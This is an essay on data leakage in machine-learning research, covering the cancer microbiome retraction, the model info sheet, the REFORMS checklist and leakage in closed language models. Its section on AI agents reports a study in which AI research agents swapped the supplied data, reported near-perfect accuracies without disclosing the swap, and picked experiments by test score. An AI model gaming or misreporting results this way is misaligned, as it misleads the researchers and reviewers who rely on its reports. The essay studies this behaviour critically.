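The first error was in the counts of microbial DNA. Poore and colleagues had set aside the DNA fragments that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. But millions of human fragments remained, and some of the microbial genomes were drafts contaminated with human DNA. The database did not include the human genome, so the software labelled many human fragments as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus*, whereas Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

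The second error was leakage. Poore and colleagues had adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples, and the adjustment gave some types of cancer distinctive values. One virus was absent from every sample but one. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for this virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the samples from all other cancers had a value that low. A model could therefore recognise most of the adrenal cancer samples by their value for a virus they did not contain.

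Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 groups of microbes and 12,803 tumors for which every original count was zero, then used Poore and colleagues' code to train models on the adjusted versions of those zeros. Across the 32 types of cancer, the typical model correctly identified 94% of the tumors of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. The researchers could not say exactly where the adjustment had gone wrong, but they suggested that information about the type of cancer had leaked in because the procedure was supervised, meaning that it used known facts about the samples.

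The critique first appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and the original team published its defense, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, in February 2024. The team reported that models trained on unadjusted counts, one batch at a time, predicted equally well. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and attributed the larger number of human fragments reported in the critique to its use of a newer version of the human genome. They also repeated the analysis with a cleaned database and with their critics' own methods, and still found microbial signatures specific to each type of cancer.

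The defense addresses the right questions, but its first two arguments are weaker than they look. Good predictions from unadjusted counts do not explain how a model could identify cancers from a table of zeros. A low share of contaminated genomes can still cause many fragments to be mislabelled. In one bladder tumor, Gihawi and colleagues matched 1.4 million pairs of fragments to *Streptococcus* genomes, and 98% of them were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of matches to about 11,000. The repeated analysis is the strongest part of the defense because it could be right even if the 2020 data were wrong, but the evidence for the signatures would then be the new analysis and not the *Nature* paper.

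*Nature* retracted the paper later in 2024. That August, the critics released a recount of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, and reported that many of the original counts had been more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had reused those counts, much as Colaresi and Mahmood, and also Wang, had reused the imputed civil war data. One of those dozen or more studies, on cancer prognosis and drug response, was retracted in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review. The dispute has also extended to a later study of fungi in tumors that used some of the same methods. Its authors argue that they have addressed the criticisms, according to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (2026).

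## Can a reporting checklist prevent leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a remedy, the model info sheet, which researchers fill in and publish with their paper. To answer its 21 questions, researchers have to argue that the test data did not influence training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan say that most papers in ML-based science make none of these arguments, though many partly address the first by reporting out-of-sample performance.

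Kapoor and Narayanan tried their model info sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. This is a weak test, because they already knew what the errors were. The original researchers may not have noticed anything while filling in the sheet. Colaresi and Mahmood, for example, did not know that the imputation had contaminated their dataset, so they could have written in good faith that their training and test data were separate. More encouragingly, Princeton University (2022) reported that people who tried the sheet had found leakage in models they built earlier, but it gave no numbers.

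Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify a checklist's answers without the paper's code and data, and that wrong answers may give reviewers false confidence. They also concede that authors and reviewers need some expertise in machine learning to catch subtle leaks. But they argue that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than a missing one. They intend the checklist as a middle ground between rerunning the analysis and taking it on trust, since reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code.

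The dependence on code and data is a serious problem in practice. Vandewiele said in 2022 that he had written to the researchers who did the premature birth studies and waited many weeks without a reply, so he rebuilt their methods from the published descriptions.

### The Princeton workshop

He was speaking at an online workshop that Kapoor, Narayanan and three students held on 28 July 2022. Narayanan had told his co-organisers he would consider 30 attendees a success. More than 1,700 people from 30 countries registered and nearly 600 watched, according to Rouse, who covered the event for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

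The organisers asked participants what the main obstacles to reproducibility were in their fields and what might fix them. They published nine replies to each question as *Participant responses on reproducibility*. Only one reply, from an anonymous computational social scientist, named data leakage as an obstacle. Rama Gullapalli, who works in pathology, complained of missing standards and commercial products too opaque to assess, and wanted computer scientists to stop ignoring experts in the field. Chris Whidden, who applies machine learning to ocean research, described messy data and clients with misconceptions about what it can do. He wanted people to check samples of a model's results directly. A respondent in bioimaging blamed a lack of knowledge about machine learning, along with the complications of European privacy law, and asked for a checklist for researchers to use before starting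 a study.

Kira Mourao, who works in biotech, liked the info sheets but thought someone would also have to police them. She suggested software that checks whether a paper's code and data are in a public repository. Taylor Johnson, a computer scientist, blamed incentives that reward novelty over careful work and warned that mandatory fixes can backfire. The nine volunteers are not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that a checklist does little about small samples, private data or the pressure to publish, though it can help people who do not know the pitfalls.

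The speakers disagreed about how checklists should be used. Michael Roberts, a mathematician who had reviewed COVID-19 imaging models, wanted journals to enforce them. He said researchers who first see the checklist at submission may have to redo much of their work, and will learn to plan for the checklist. Michael Lones, who wrote a guide to machine-learning pitfalls, liked the idea but worried that most checklists are too technical for the people who need them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, had seen people from other fields struggle with the vocabulary of the checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She also favored enforcing good practice, but with a separate checklist for each field.

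When asked whether standard software could prevent these errors, Momin Malik, a data scientist at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that a valid split keeps related cases together, but the data alone cannot reveal in general which cases are related. Researchers have to assume some structure, such as a time series or a social network, before software can split the data accordingly. Malik concluded that choosing the approach takes someone who knows the subject. A checklist can require researchers to state which approach they chose, but they still have to make that choice themselves.

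### How REFORMS works

Most of the workshop's speakers and organisers then joined other researchers to write a broader checklist. The 19 authors included Roberts, Lones, Raji and Malik. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group started from the usual steps of a machine-learning study and reviewed the literature on errors at each step. They also drew on three existing checklists, one from NeurIPS and two from medicine: TRIPOD, for models that predict patients' health, and CLAIM, for medical imaging. The group met online, edited the list together, cut items that would apply to only a few studies, and separately flagged anything unclear. *Science Advances* published the final version on 1 May 2024.

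Most of the people who agreed on the checklist already worked on reproducibility. They did not test the draft on researchers new to machine learning, whom Lones and Raji were worried about. They responded to that worry mainly by writing guidelines that explain what each question requires and where to read more. The group rejected Raji's preference for separate checklists, arguing that the same errors recur in every field.

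REFORMS has 32 questions in eight modules, which follow the order of a study. They cover the study's goals (3 questions), computational reproducibility (5), data quality (7), pre-processing (3), modelling (6), data leakage (3), metrics and uncertainty (3), and generalisability and limitations (2). Authors note where in the paper they address each item. They do not have to comply strictly with the checklist, and they decide with referees which items are relevant.

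To illustrate the three leakage questions, suppose a team uses hospital records to predict, 24 hours after admission, which patients will later develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The answers below are invented.

| What the item asks for | A poor answer | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justify that pre-processing and modelling used only the training data | "We held out 20% of the data for testing." | "We split the data before any other step. We filled gaps with medians from the training set, chose features by cross-validation within it, and scored only the final model on the test set." |
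| Explain how you dealt with duplicates and related cases | "We removed duplicate rows." | "Some patients had several admissions. We kept all of a patient's admissions in the same set." |
| Justify that every feature is legitimate | "All features are clinically relevant." | "Every feature dates from the first 24 hours. We left out antibiotics, because doctors may prescribe them when they already suspect sepsis." |

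A model could still have leakage even if all the poor answers were true. A team can hold out 20% of its data after filling in missing values using all of it, and a feature can be clinically relevant because it reveals the diagnosis. Epic, a health technology company, made the antibiotics mistake in a sepsis model that it released to hospitals across the US. The good answers could also be false, but a reader with the code could check them.

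REFORMS has far fewer questions about leakage than the info sheet, although its other modules cover some of the same issues. For example, REFORMS replaces the info sheet's argument about the test population with two questions, one about the population of interest and one about whether the data represent it. REFORMS mainly adds questions about other errors, several of which appeared in the civil war papers. It asks for the percentage of missing data for each outcome, a justification of the baselines and estimates of uncertainty.

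The REFORMS checklist also covers errors of interpretation, where the analysis may be right but the paper overstates the findings. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the blog post that announced the preprint, gives the example of papers that describe a model as suitable for clinical use without evidence that it works outside the test conditions.

The first leakage question has a weakness: it treats all contamination alike. The preprint's opening example of leakage is normalising features (putting them on a common scale) using the training and test data together, which hardly changed the scores in Roth's experiments. Vandewiele had drawn a more useful distinction at the workshop between steps that use the outcome and steps that do not. He suggested asking whether you could calculate all of a new case's features without knowing its outcome. A question like that would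 direct attention to the most damaging leaks.

### Is there evidence that checklists reduce errors?

The REFORMS group hoped that journals would require the checklist for publication, according to Lyon (2024), in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*. No journal is known to require it, and no known study has examined whether authors comply with it or whether it reduces errors. The EQUATOR Network's catalogue of reporting guidelines for health research includes an entry for it, *REFORMS*. But the catalogue already held more than 500 checklists in 2023, so a listing is weak evidence that a checklist is used.

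The case for a leakage checklist rests on evidence from older checklists. About half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. Kapoor and colleagues report that the share rose above 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended including them. This is a large increase for a voluntary measure, but the checklist was part of a wider reproducibility program that year, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the program. The figure also measures only whether papers shared code, not whether the code was correct.

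The medical evidence has the same gap. Kapoor and colleagues support the claim that checklists help by citing two systematic reviews, one on clinical trials and one on preclinical research, but both concern the quality of reporting. A 2024 review, *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, found better scores in studies that followed TRIPOD than in those that did not. But careful teams are more likely to follow a checklist, so we can't tell whether TRIPOD made them more careful. More than 60% of the studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

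Researchers do not always report what a checklist asks for, even when one is available. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, a 2025 review, compared cancer studies with a checklist called CREMLS. Nearly all (98%) reported the results of internal validation, but 98% gave no details of a sample size calculation and 69% did not mention known problems with their data. The high figure for validation does not show that the studies avoided leakage, because a leaky validation also counts as reported. In a 2024 review of cancer models, *Machine learning models including patient-reported outcome data in oncology*, the reviewers warned that MI-CLAIM, the checklist they used, measures reporting and should not be used to judge the modelling. They also found some of its items hard to score objectively.

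A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could plant leaks in some papers, give half the reviewers a checklist, and count how many leaks and false alarms each group reports. Or a journal could assign the checklist at random to teams planning a study and have someone audit their code afterwards. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to believe that checklists make papers more informative, but it's a guess that they also reduce leaks. They probably help prevent beginners' errors, such as having no test set, but probably not errors like the rfImpute leak, which reviewers and critics missed even though they had the code.

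### AI agents as analysts and auditors

AI agents can now write and run whole analyses, and they could also do some of the checking that reviewers have no time for. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied both uses in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up, on an invented task that could not have been in the underlying language models' training data.

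Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would use the test answers by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that test answers had leaked into training. They ran each system 20 times and found no such leakage, but some scores were too high for another reason. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated itself, and in four of those it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The finished papers often did not mention the replacement.

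Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. After the reversal, the share of cases in which the system picked the bottom candidate rose from 0% to 49% for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1% to 10% for Agent Laboratory. This kind of selection could be a bigger problem with agents than with human researchers, because agents can run far more experiments.

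For the auditing test, Luo and colleagues took 200 research projects and planted leakage in half of them by changing the code so that the training set included the test set. They asked a language model to identify the faulty ones. Given only the paper, the model was right 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Given the code and logs as well, it was right 80% of the time, catching 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagging 22% of the sound projects.

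Luo and colleagues describe altering the code and logs but not the papers, so the papers probably contained no trace of the leak, which would explain the auditor's low score. If one paper in ten has leakage, then out of 1,000 papers, an auditor with these rates would flag 83 of the 100 faulty ones and 198 of the 900 sound ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. It could still be useful for deciding which papers a person should check.

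Language models can find leakage that is visible in a paper. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a 2021 paper on recognising hand and body gestures from a drone. The paper reported about 99% accuracy, but it had data from only six people and apparently split individual video frames at random, which would have put the same people in both the training and test sets. All six models identified the problem. However, the prompt asked specifically whether the results were free of leakage, and Varga did not test a sound paper for comparison, so models that reported leakage in every paper would have produced the same result.

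Luo and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. They also recommend that journals require the code and the full log of every experiment with any AI-generated paper. That advice should last longer, because even a perfect auditor would need both to find a leak that the paper does not reveal. AI agents also make written assurances less valuable, since a researcher can have one answer all 32 REFORMS questions fluently in minutes, whether or not anyone has checked that the answers are true.

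### Language models trained on unknown data

Researchers can answer the leakage questions in both checklists only if they know what data the model was trained on. With a commercial language model, they don't know this, because the company trained it on a vast, undisclosed collection of text. An economist might use such a model to predict share prices from old news headlines without knowing whether its training text included those headlines and reports of what happened next.

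Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call this training leakage. Their paper, revised in December 2025, expresses the problem as a quantity for each text that was in the training data:

P(in training data | researcher sampled it) ÷ P(in training data) − 1

If a text had a 30% chance of being in the training data, but a 90% chance given that the researcher sampled it, the value is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 − 1 = 2. A value of zero means the researcher's sample is no more likely than other relevant texts to have been in the training data. If the values tend to be positive and the model does better on texts it has seen, the measured error will be too low.

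Ludwig and colleagues looked for training leakage in descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, predicted from the description alone whether each bill would pass the House of Representatives, and was right 91.2% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time, though Ludwig and colleagues treat the model's accuracy as impressive and in need of explanation. Their other test is more convincing. They gave the model the first half of each description and asked it to write the rest, and it reproduced 344 of them exactly. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction reduced that number only to 330. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact matches from 60 to 73.

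A model's ability to recite a bill's description does not prove that its training data included whether the bill passed. Ludwig and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Sarkar and Vafa, who prompted another model, Llama 2, to predict the risks facing companies from earnings calls held in late 2019. Its predictions mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

Since instructions do not work, researchers have to prevent leakage through the design of the study. They can use a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public and fixed, and test it only on documents published after the weights were released. They can also use documents that have always been confidential. The need for fixed weights rules out many commercial models, which their makers may change without notice. Sending test data to such a model can also create a leak, because the company may use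 the data for later training.

Ludwig and colleagues also allow a random sample from a complete, known collection, such as every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020. Random sampling makes the quantity described above equal to zero, because papers enter the sample by chance. But the model may still have memorised many of the papers in the collection. In that case, the result is a fair estimate of the model's performance on that collection but a poor guide to its performance on next year's papers.

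Leakage already seems common in computer security, where researchers use language models to find flaws in software. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in security research. In an experiment, its authors added between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data, and the models' scores rose almost in proportion. They also looked for one of the test datasets in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and did not find it. That makes leakage less likely for that dataset, but a developer could still have obtained it privately.

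The REFORMS preprint barely deals with leakage in closed pretrained models. It includes large pretrained models in its definition of machine learning, notes that commercial ones can change without adequate notice, and leaves authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for them. An honest researcher using a closed model would often have to answer the first leakage question with "we don't know". Readers could at least use that answer to judge how much to trust the score.
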